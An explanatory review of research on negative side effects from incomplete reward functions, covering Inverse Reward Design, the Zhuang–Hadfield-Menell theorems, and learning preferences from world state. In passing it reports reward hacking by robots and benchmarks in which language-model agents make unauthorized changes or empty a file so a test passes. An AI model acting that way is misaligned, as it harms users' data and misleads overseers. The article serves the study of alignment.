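# Unspecified features: how incomplete reward functions cause negative side effects

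## How leaving a feature out of the reward leads to damage

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what happens in the world, and a program (the agent) picks the behavior that earns the highest score. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of a household robot. Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its path. The shortest route runs over the vase, so the robot breaks it. Researchers call this a negative side effect, meaning harm that an agent does to something its reward function leaves out while pursuing what the function rewards.

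A few definitions make the example exact. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action*, such as a step north, leads from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. A *feature* is a measurable property of a state or path, such as the number of broken vases. A common way to write a reward function is as a weighted sum of features:

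r(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

Here fᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s, and the weight wᵢ determines how much that feature raises or lowers the reward.

Suppose the robot has 20 steps and earns one point for every step it spends at the door. The route over the vase takes 4 steps and earns 16 points, while the detour takes 6 steps and earns 14. Broken vases have a weight of zero, so the robot takes the shorter route. If Alice had given broken vases a weight of −1 per step, a vase broken on step 2 would subtract 18 points over the remaining 18 steps. The shorter route would then earn −2 points, so the robot would take the detour.

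*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls the function that a designer writes the *proxy reward*, and the function that would express everything the designer wants, which nobody has ever written down, the *true reward*. A feature that matters in the true reward but is missing from the proxy is an *unspecified feature*, and most research on side effects is a search for evidence about such features. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, for instance, infers a reward function from a person's behavior, assuming that the behavior roughly maximizes it. It usually models the person as choosing almost at random between two actions when their expected total rewards are nearly the same, and as almost always taking the better one when the difference is large.

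### Side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) traces negative side effects to indifference. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives every other aspect a weight of zero. If vases have zero weight, the robot has no reason either to break them or to spare them, so it will break one for even the smallest gain on its task, which in the example above was two steps.

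Alice can easily protect one vase by adding a penalty for breaking it. But there may be many kinds of "vase", as Amodei and colleagues point out. A robot that has to move a box across a room could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can expect to identify and penalize every such disruption in advance. The designer wants something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense", but nobody knows how to write that as a formula.

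*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that side effects do harm more often than good because the surroundings they disrupt already tend to reflect what people prefer. Some side effects are still welcome, and a method that suppresses all side effects will suppress those too.

Reward hacking is a different fault, in which the agent scores highly on the proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in it, without achieving what the designer meant. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes and closes its eyes. In another of their examples, the designer rewards bleach use because it correlates with clean offices, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. The two faults differ in whether the agent completes the task. The robot that breaks the vase still reaches the door, while the robot with its eyes shut leaves the office dirty. A longer list of things to protect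 would not fix the second problem, because the flaw is in how the reward measures the task. One reward can have both faults. For example, a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans might knock over a vase so that it can sweep up the pieces.

### Why nobody writes the complete list

An old problem in AI suggests that Alice could not simply write a longer list. Anyone who describes an action in formal logic has to state both what the action changes and what it leaves alone. For example, someone describing how a box is moved must also state that the walls stay the same color and the lights stay on. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called this the frame problem. Shah and colleagues see the same gap in reward functions. Designers remember to specify the task but forget to specify what should stay the same, such as an unbroken vase, because those things are already in order.

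The comparison is limited because a default in logic only affects what a program concludes. A writer can specify that anything unmentioned stays the same, and a reasoning program will then draw the right conclusions, but this doesn't stop a robot from breaking a vase. The robot's reward needs a term that penalizes change, and someone must decide which changes count.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) approaches the same problem from economics. Economists have long studied how one person can get another to act on their behalf. The ideal instrument is a complete contingent contract, which fixes what the other party receives for every action in every state of the world. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write. For example, a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a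 hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Contracts have gaps because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance, because thinking through and drafting more terms costs more than it seems worth, and because some terms depend on facts that no court could verify. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers fail to think of everything, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield link to negative side effects. Designers also decide at some point to stop adding cases, and they may care about things that no known technique lets them build into a reward. On this view, misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so it makes little sense to treat it as one designer's carelessness.

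Human contracts are incomplete too, but they work tolerably well because law and custom supply the missing terms. Someone buying peas does not have to write that they should be edible. A reward function has no such background, and an agent that only maximizes the reward will not add the missing terms itself. Designers can revise a reward after seeing what goes wrong, and some leave it incomplete because they plan to do this. This works when the damage shows up early and someone can still repair it.

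### Three depths of omission

Omissions differ in how much of the missing feature is already available to the agent. The mildest case is an *unweighted* feature, which the agent already computes but which has zero weight in the proxy reward. In the simulated room where Shah and colleagues test their method, the number of broken vases is already on the robot's list of features, so repairing the reward means changing one weight.

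An *unnamed* feature appears in the raw observations, but nobody has built a detector that turns it into a quantity that can be given a weight in the reward. In the harder versions of Lavaland, the grid world that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, lava changes the robot's sensor readings, but the designer never made an indicator for it. The proxy reward therefore has no weight for lava that could be corrected, and any score it gives lava comes from detectors that the designer trained on something else.

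An *unrepresented* feature does not affect anything the agent observes. Two states s and s′ can then differ in true reward while f(s) = f(s′), so every choice of weights gives them the same score. A robot with a camera but no microphone cannot distinguish a quiet cleaning run from one that wakes a baby in the next room, however much video it collects. The closest analogue in contract law is a term that no court can verify.

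Which case a feature falls under depends on the agent as much as on the feature. If designers give the robot a microphone, the noise becomes an unnamed feature, and if they then train a detector for it, the noise becomes an unweighted one. Both changes require someone to know that noise matters.

### How much a designer can lose

A zero weight explains why the vase breaks, but not how bad the outcome can get. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model. A state is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each of which the human values. The human's true utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. When C(s) = 0, increasing one attribute therefore requires decreasing another.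 Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ below which it cannot fall.

The robot receives a proxy utility that counts only J of the L attributes. It moves the world through feasible states and eventually maximizes the proxy. The vase example fits this model if time is the scarce resource, because sparing the vase takes two extra steps.

Theorem 1 describes where such a robot ends up. If the state settles at some point s\*, then s\*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out, meaning that each of these attributes sinks to its floor. Suppose one of them stood above its floor at s\*. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does count. This would increase its score, so s\* would not be the end point. The theorem alone does not show that the outcome is bad, since the floor may be tolerable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that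 the end point need not be a poor one.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy does damage. The first is that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that bₖ, the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute k, is low enough. If the first condition holds, then for any level u, however low, any continuous, strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and any unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that, if bₖ < B, fully optimizing the proxy brings true utility down to u or lower.

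By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility of at least u. From that state, the robot can still raise a counted attribute by lowering attribute k, provided k is above its floor. The resulting proxy score is higher than that of any feasible state with utility of at least u, so a robot that maximizes the proxy must end in a state with utility below u.

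The theorem's converse also holds, so if compactness fails, a robot can push some incomplete proxy to its maximum while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Incompleteness alone therefore does not guarantee ruin. Ruin depends on whether trading one attribute for another eventually makes the human worse off, which tends to happen when each further unit of an attribute is worth less to the human or takes more resources to produce.

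Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, and the sum of the four squares cannot exceed 100. The designer uses A + B as a proxy because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The figures below come from a calculation on this example that sets a minimum of 0 for every attribute and starts with high diversity and well-being.

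| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy: A + B | True utility: A + B + C + D |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78) | 4 | 17.6 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises, peaks and then falls well below where it began. This happens because each additional unit of A reduces C by more than the last. Since the budget uses squares, the reduction is about A/C units. At the start this is 2/6.78, or 0.3 of a unit, much less than the unit of A gained. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the loss equals the gain. By (7, 7, 1, 1) the robot gives up seven units of diversity for each unit of revenue, and it continues because the proxy does not include diversity. A designer who checked the system only before true utility peaked would have seen both measures improve and concluded that the proxy worked.

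The floor at 0 limits the loss here. However long the robot optimizes A + B, true utility ends up at 14.1, which is a large gain for a world that starts at (1, 1, 1, 1) with a true utility of 4. A lower floor wouldn't change the result in this example, because negative values also use up the budget when squared.

The loss in Theorem 2 is unlimited only if lowering an attribute always frees a little more of the budget for the others, and the floor is low enough for the robot to keep lowering it. For example, in a variant that is not in the paper, let exp(A) + exp(B) + exp(C) + exp(D) be at most 100. With the floor at −10, full optimization of A + B leaves a true utility of about −12. With the floor at −100, it leaves about −192, yet the proxy gains less than two millionths of a point from the lower floor. As with the vase, but on a larger scale, the robot accepts any loss in the attributes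 its reward omits for a tiny gain in those it includes. Requiring the robot to hold C and D fixed would prevent this trade, but that requires some way of telling it what C and D are.

The damage an incomplete reward causes depends on the agent's capability. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a highly capable agent with a fixed objective over outcomes avoids catastrophe only if the objective carries enough information about the true reward. The amount needed becomes enormous when any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, though an extension allows for groups of outcomes with equal value. Real preferences are surely more regular. They also prove that, under a mild condition, however little information a designer can convey, some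 proxy leaves the designer better off than at the start if the agent's capability is limited enough.

### Measurements on language-model agents

Robots in grid worlds are very different from the agents people now use, which are language models that carry out requests by sending email, editing files or running commands. Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure whether such agents do damage while completing ordinary, harmless requests.

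*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) introduced SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized, and a program compares this list with the changes the agent made. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket.

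The 12.8% includes runs on 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask before acting and any change counts as a violation. These tasks have no goal to fail, so every run on them counts as a success. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal made unauthorized changes. SABENCH also measures whether a change was permitted, not whether it did harm, so some violations, such as a stray comment on a ticket, may be harmless.

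*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), presented in November, contains 150 coding tasks, each with one test for the result and another for a designated kind of damage. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same material twice. The agent merges the files correctly but prevents a second merge by emptying the source file. Four leading agents averaged 95.1% on task accuracy, but they completed only 37.0% of the tasks without the designated harm.

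This rate doesn't show how often users encounter such harm, because Chen and colleagues chose tasks that had already elicited it. They had models reword ordinary tasks until weaker agents both succeeded and did damage, collected 1,046 such cases, and kept the 150 that scored best for quality. Human annotators checked 25 of the 150 and rejected 4 as invalid. The result does show that stronger agents do damage on many of the same tasks as weaker ones.

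These agents also don't work from a hand-written reward. They follow instructions and interpret them using what they learned in training about what people usually want, so leaving a file out of an instruction does not give it a weight of zero. The comparison with the vase works best for the emptied file. The request mentions the source file but doesn't specify that its contents should stay the same, emptying the file is a quick way to get the result, and a test that checks only the result passes. The comparison works less well for the extra ticket comment, because commenting brings the agent no closer to its goal and a planner that gave tickets zero weight would have had no reason to change one.

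## Inverse Reward Design: treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function usually has certain situations in mind and checks that the reward produces good behavior in them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, and should remain uncertain about what the designer wants in others. For example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass, and to prefer dirt. She never thinks of lava. A reward that heavily penalized lava would have produced the same behavior on her lava-free training maps, so her reward is not evidence that she is indifferent to lava. Inverse Reward Design (IRD) is the problem of inferring the true reward from the written reward, called the proxy reward, and the environment it was meant for.

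Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. IRD similarly interprets a reward by comparing it with others Alice could have written.

### Working backward from the proxy

The agent needs the proxy Alice wrote, the set of proxies she could have written, a set of candidate true rewards, a model of the training environment, and a model of how a robot behaves when given a reward. It also needs a prior, which is a probability for each candidate before the agent considers the proxy.

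IRD assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy the better the resulting behavior is in training, as judged by the true reward. Let w be the true weights, and let F(v) be the feature totals that a robot following proxy v collects on average in training. The true reward of that behavior is then w·F(v), and the probability that Alice writes v is

P(v | w) = exp(β w·F(v)) / Z(w)

The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at high values she almost always picks one of the best. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·F(v′)) over every proxy v′ she could have written. Bayes' rule turns this into the posterior, the probability of each candidate given the proxy:

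P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·F(v)) / Z(w)

For example, suppose that reaching the target adds 10 to the true reward, each dirt cell subtracts 1, and each grass cell subtracts either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability. On the training map, the robot can cross 4 grass cells or go around them over 8 dirt cells. Alice chooses between a proxy that sends the robot across the grass and one that sends it around, and she picks the second. The detour earns 10 − 8 = 2 under either grass penalty, so exp(β w·F(v)) is the same for both candidate rewards and only Z(w) differs. If the grass penalty is 1, crossing the grass earns 6, and with β = 0.5 Alice would choose the detour only 12% of the time. If the penalty is 3, crossing earns −2, and she would choose the detour 88% of the time. The posterior probability that the penalty is 3 is therefore 88%.

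Z(w) has only two terms here, but a real designer could write any of infinitely many proxies. Each term also requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do. Z(w) is different for each candidate, so the agent can't ignore it as it could a shared constant.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies, plans with each, and sums over only those. The second computes how the robot would behave in training under Alice's proxy, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had demonstrated that behavior β times. It therefore compares the robot's path with other paths it could have taken, rather than comparing Alice's proxy with other proxies. β is higher when the robot assumes Alice is better at designing rewards.

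### Planning for the worst case

No route in training touches lava, so the lava entry in F(v) is zero for every proxy. The lava weight therefore affects neither exp(β w·F(v)) nor Z(w), and if the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, its posterior equals its prior. Suppose this prior gives the lava weight a value of −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. At test time, the short route crosses 4 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, while the detour crosses 8 dirt cells.

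| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over lava | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A literal agent, whose proxy gives lava a weight of zero, scores the lava route 6 and the detour 2, so it crosses the lava. An agent that averages over the posterior gets the same scores and also crosses, so the inference alone doesn't change the agent's behavior. Only an agent that judges each route by its worst case takes the detour. The drawback of this risk-averse planning is that the agent would also avoid the unfamiliar cell if it held a pot of gold.

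Worst-case planning also depends on where the programmer sets a feature's zero. Suppose the lava feature is the number of lava cells minus one, which makes it 0 on the short route and −1 on the detour. For any given lava weight, the difference in score between the two routes is the same as before, so the literal and averaging agents still choose the same routes. But the short route now scores 6 under every weight, while the detour scores −8 if the lava weight is +10, so the worst-case planner crosses the lava.

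The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so the planner must compare each plan with a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three: the robot's initial state, the average feature totals from training, and a measure of how much reward the available paths offer under each candidate reward function. The training averages worked best. The researchers suggest this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a path like those from training. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. Impact penalties require a similar choice of baseline.

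"Inverse Reward Design" also reports that taking the worst case separately at each step was much more robust than taking it once for the whole path. The planner has only a limited sample of candidate rewards, and taking the worst case for the whole path requires one of them to be pessimistic about every type of terrain at once.

A newer form of worst-case planning still needs a reference point. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation with the proxy across the situations this policy visits, and they maximize performance under the worst reward consistent with that correlation. In five environments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that optimizes a single proxy and penalizes departures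 from the reference policy. However, their guarantee covers only behavior that stays within the situations the reference policy visits, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be elsewhere.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, where each cell is a target, dirt, grass or lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

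In the easiest version, the robot had a named feature for each terrain, including lava, and IRD with worst-case planning avoided the lava. A second version tested reward hacking with two sensors whose readings agreed during training. At test time, lava produced the target's reading on one sensor and grass's reading on the other. An agent that took the written reward literally could head for the lava, while the IRD agent preferred the target, where both sensors agreed.

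In the harder versions, the terrain types were unnamed features, and the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give the target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and did this in one of two ways. The first was to fit a linear function to the raw observations, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. IRD did about as well here as with named features. Training fixes only those combinations of the 50 weights that affect behavior on familiar terrain. Candidate reward functions that match on dirt and grass can therefore differ on lava, and the worst-case planner avoids cells where they differ.

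The second way was to train a classifier to recognize the three familiar terrains and attach the rewards to its outputs. All the methods did much worse this way. The classifier had to assign each lava cell to a familiar category, and there was a fair chance it would label at least one of them as the target. Classifying the cells this way discards much of the evidence that they are unusual before the inference begins.

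### Where the inference fails

IRD can only find a true reward that resembles one of its candidates, and in these experiments every candidate is linear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that linear candidates would probably fail if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values. A linear reward has to score a gray cell halfway between a black one and a white one, even if gray means lava. IRD offers no protection when a feature isn't represented at all, because no candidate can depend on that feature, so the planner has no uncertainty about it that would make it cautious.

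Planning inside the inference also takes so much computation that the experiments were limited to simple environments. The model of the designer is simple too, since it treats errors as independent, whereas real designers may repeat the same kind of mistake.

IRD also assumes that Alice's proxy works well in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) drop this assumption in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method adds a learned correction to the written reward. A person compares what the robot does under the current reward with what a reference policy does, and the method mainly lowers the reward for behavior that the proxy rewarded too highly. On reward-hacking benchmarks with simulated human answers, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

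### Asking the designer

An IRD agent can be uncertain about familiar things as well as new ones. In the lava example, it largely just avoids what is new, because the posterior is no more informative than the prior and all the caution comes from the planner. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a different example, a flight-shopping agent. Alice adjusts its reward until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, and never notices that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. A novelty detector would not flag overnight flights, because they were among the options, but her reward still doesn't show how much she dislikes them.

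Their solution is for the agent to ask Alice to choose from a small set of reward functions, selected so that her answer should be as informative as possible. The agent then updates its posterior with IRD. In one query, Alice chooses between a reward function that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, so ordinary IRD would never have learned which she prefers. In tests with a simulated designer, as few as five answers to small queries, even randomly chosen ones, led to better decisions in new environments than full IRD. The agent could also learn a reward function with interactions between features by asking only about linear reward functions.

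In these tests, the agent planned with the average of the posterior, while *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such queries with risk-averse planning. Neither change lets the agent learn what lava is worth if no training map contains it. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature absent from training, and suggest having the agent help design the training environments so that it could show Alice the missing feature.

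Alice may also be wrong about how the world works. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot that can press two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If Alice confuses the switches, any reward she would approve makes the robot press the wrong one. The paper concludes that there may be no single true reward for IRD to recover. However, the example depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a particular switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would work under both Alice's beliefs and the facts.

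Their method uses the proxy to infer which states Alice wants the robot to visit or avoid. It assumes that the robot knows how she pictures the world. If no optimal plan in that picture visits a state, the state might be forbidden, and if every optimal plan visits it, it might be a goal. The robot looks for a plan that works in the real world, avoids every state that might be forbidden and visits every state that might be a goal. If it finds none, it asks questions such as "do I need to avoid s?". In grids of 9 to 144 cells, it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task. A modified version of IRD violated between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average, but this is weak evidence against IRD, because the modified version skipped the posterior and could not ask questions. The questioning robot is also cautious by default, so if it can walk around the pot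 of gold, it will do so without asking.

### Finding the right question

A robot that learns from demonstrations has a similar problem. If a person carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances, the distance may not matter to them, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that uses this variation to decide what to ask about. It measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or did not matter. A language model removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

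In simulation, adding one to five targeted demonstrations to the original ten generally improved the learned reward more than adding demonstrations of randomly chosen features. The evidence from people is weaker. When twelve participants taught a real robot arm, the score of the learned reward rose by 0.021 if the robot named the feature, on a scale where 1 is the full range of scores among the test paths. The score fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its current behavior instead. But the gain depended on giving the new demonstrations extra weight for the named feature. Without that weight, the score fell by 0.017 even with the explanation, and the differences were no longer statistically significant when every condition used the same weighting. The explanation also always named the correct feature. Participants didn't find the task any less demanding with the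 explanation, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

Asking for more demonstrations relies on someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the feature. Five months later, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) had the robot show two paths and ask which was better. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the underspecified ones, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. The most informative questions are then about the underspecified features. In simulation, this scored 13.0% higher than standard preference learning after 5 questions and 11.3% higher after 10, and the largest gap was 30.8%.

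In a study with 12 people, the revised starting beliefs and an explanation of what to focus on both improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 in the earlier study, where a different group moved the arm by hand. However, the study supplied the correct diagnosis of which features were underspecified. A wrong diagnosis would make the robot discard something it had learned correctly. Both methods also need a list of candidate features, so they can determine how much the distance from the laptop matters only if that distance is already on the list.

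### Teaching the robot a new feature

If the list lacks the feature, a person has to teach it to the robot. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020), the robot starts with a correction, such as a person pushing its arm away from a laptop, and estimates how well its known features explain the push. If they explain it poorly, the robot asks for *feature traces*, in which the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is absent.

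A neural network then learns a new feature from the raw positions. The feature's value should fall along each trace, and all traces should have similar starting values and similar ending values. A few traces provide a lot of training data because every pair of points on a trace gives a comparison, so a trace of 39 points gives 741. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the original push to adjust that weight.

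On a real robot arm, this produced rewards closer to the true one than inverse reinforcement learning with a neural network did, even though the neural network received more data. In a simulated version, 12 people gave 10 traces for each of three features. The features they taught were far better than random and not significantly different from those taught by experts. But all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

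Arm movements can also be ambiguous. If a cup stands next to the laptop, every trace that leads away from the laptop also leads away from the cup. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) has the person move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable, so only the objects that moved can explain the change. In a test with a laptop and a cup, none of the models trained on arm movements learned that only the laptop mattered. With traces in which the laptop moved instead, a model that describes each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned a feature close to the correct one.

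In another test, a robot was supposed to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. Two of the models learned almost perfectly that the robot didn't need to avoid the laptop when the cup was closed, but they could do so only because the programmers had already given them an input for whether a cup was open. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested whether other people would choose equally informative edits.

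## Learning preferences from the state people have left the world in

Answering a robot's questions, demonstrating features and rearranging objects all take someone's time. Shah and colleagues propose learning from the state of the room when the robot arrives, which takes no extra time because the people living there have already been acting on their preferences. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, people have probably been walking around it.

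In the blog post *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) give the example of someone who enters a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. The visitor has probably never faced this situation, but still takes care not to knock the cards down, because someone must have built the house and nobody would put in that much effort without caring about the result.

The inference depends on whether an action leaves a trace. In Alice's room, walking on the carpet changes nothing, so the robot would find the same room whether or not she minds. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that shows footprints. If that carpet is pristine, people must have avoided walking on it, and the robot can infer that it should too.

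### Simulating Alice's past

Shah and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot observes a single state, s₀, at the moment it starts work. It also has a list of features, a model of how the world responds to actions, and an assumption about how many steps Alice has been acting. It sees none of her actions, so this is inverse reinforcement learning from one state. For any candidate weights w, the robot can calculate how likely s₀ would be if Alice had been acting on w:

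p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(start) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, w) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The sum runs over every past that ends in s₀. For each past, the robot multiplies the probability of the starting state, the probability π that Alice chooses each action, and the probability P of each resulting state.

A simplified example, which is not in the paper, shows how the evidence accumulates. Alice can take either of two equally long routes, one of which runs through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she picks at random, and it survives each trip with probability 0.5. If breaking it lowers her reward by 2 units, it survives each trip with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. After one trip, the vase is 1.8 times as likely to be intact if she cares about it as if she doesn't. After five trips, it is about 17 times as likely.

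The evidence is stronger if Alice has to go out of her way to spare the vase. Suppose the route through the vase is shorter and saves her 1 unit. An indifferent Alice would then spare the vase on only 27% of trips and a careful one on 73%, so if it survives five trips, the likelihood ratio is about 148 to 1 in favor of care. But if no sensible route passes the vase, it survives whether or not she cares about it, so the ratio is 1 and the robot learns nothing about her preference, however long she has lived there.

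To find the best weights, RLSP starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that makes s₀ more likely. If actions have predictable results, that direction is

∇ ln p(s₀ | w) = E[F(past) − F(w)]

F(past) is the feature totals along a past that ends in s₀. F(w) is the expected totals if Alice began in the same starting state as that past and acted on w. E averages over the pasts that end in s₀, weighted by their probability. If chance plays a part, a further term corrects for it.

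Suppose the robot currently guesses that Alice is indifferent to broken vases. About half of her simulated trips break the vase, but none of the pasts that end with an intact vase do. The difference for broken vases is therefore negative, so their weight falls. In the two-route example, a larger penalty always makes an intact vase more likely, so the weight would fall forever without a prior that favors weights near zero. The intact vase shows that Alice minds breakage, but the robot's estimate of how much she minds depends partly on the prior.

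The inferred weights are not much use alone. The robot assumes that Alice was working toward s₀, so it will usually conclude that s₀ is about as good as the world gets, and do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the proxy reward back in:

final weights = Alice's inferred weights + λ · proxy weights

The number λ determines how much weight the task gets relative to everything the robot has inferred. An alternative method, building the proxy into the prior, worked about equally well.

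### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three other robots in five grid worlds. One robot follows the proxy literally. Another receives a penalty whenever the features deviate from those of s₀. The last uses relative reachability, which penalizes making states harder to reach. In the results below, the RLSP robot is given Alice's starting state.

| World | Proxy alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
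|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

They designed these worlds to show particular strengths and weaknesses, so the number of successes matters less than the reasons for them.

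The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The deviation penalty counts the train's movement as a deviation, so the robot immediately breaks the train to keep it still. The RLSP robot gives no weight to the train's position, because no preference about it helps to explain s₀.

In the apple world, the proxy reward is zero everywhere. The robot finds two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started, infers that she wants apples there, and picks more. Neither penalty can produce this behavior, because a penalty only gives the robot reasons to leave things alone, and here it should pick more apples.

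In the battery world, a train stops unless someone gives it a new battery every 10 steps. Alice started with two batteries, and the robot finds one battery and a running train. In the hard version, the proxy rewards only standing at the purple door. The RLSP robot infers that Alice used a battery to keep the train going, so it delivers the other one and otherwise stays at the door. Both penalties, by contrast, count using up the battery as a side effect. The RLSP robot also wrongly infers that Alice dislikes batteries, since that would explain the missing battery almost as well. This does no harm here, but it might in a house where the robot could throw batteries away.

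### When the vase was never in danger

The far-away vase stands on the robot's route but nowhere near Alice's. She would have had no reason to walk through it, so the robot infers a weight near zero and breaks the vase. The two penalties protect this vase because they don't depend on where Alice walked.

The problem arises partly because RLSP returns a single best estimate. A weight near zero can mean either that the evidence points to indifference or that there is no evidence, and the robot treats both cases alike. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the whole posterior. In principle, this would let the robot plan for the worst case, as in Inverse Reward Design, and walk around the vase. The sampling version was slower and noisier in early experiments, and they did not test it further.

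Oddly, the robot does better when it doesn't know where Alice started. If it considers every starting state equally likely, some of the pasts it simulates begin at the purple door, where Alice's shortest path to her goal would have run through the vase. The intact vase then suggests that she took care to avoid it, so the robot avoids it too. Shah and colleagues describe this as a protection against overfitting to a few possible pasts. But the robot's inference is mistaken, and it spares the vase only by luck, because Alice actually started in the far corner and was never going to break it. The same reasoning would lead the robot to protect a piece of junk that happened to lie out of her way.

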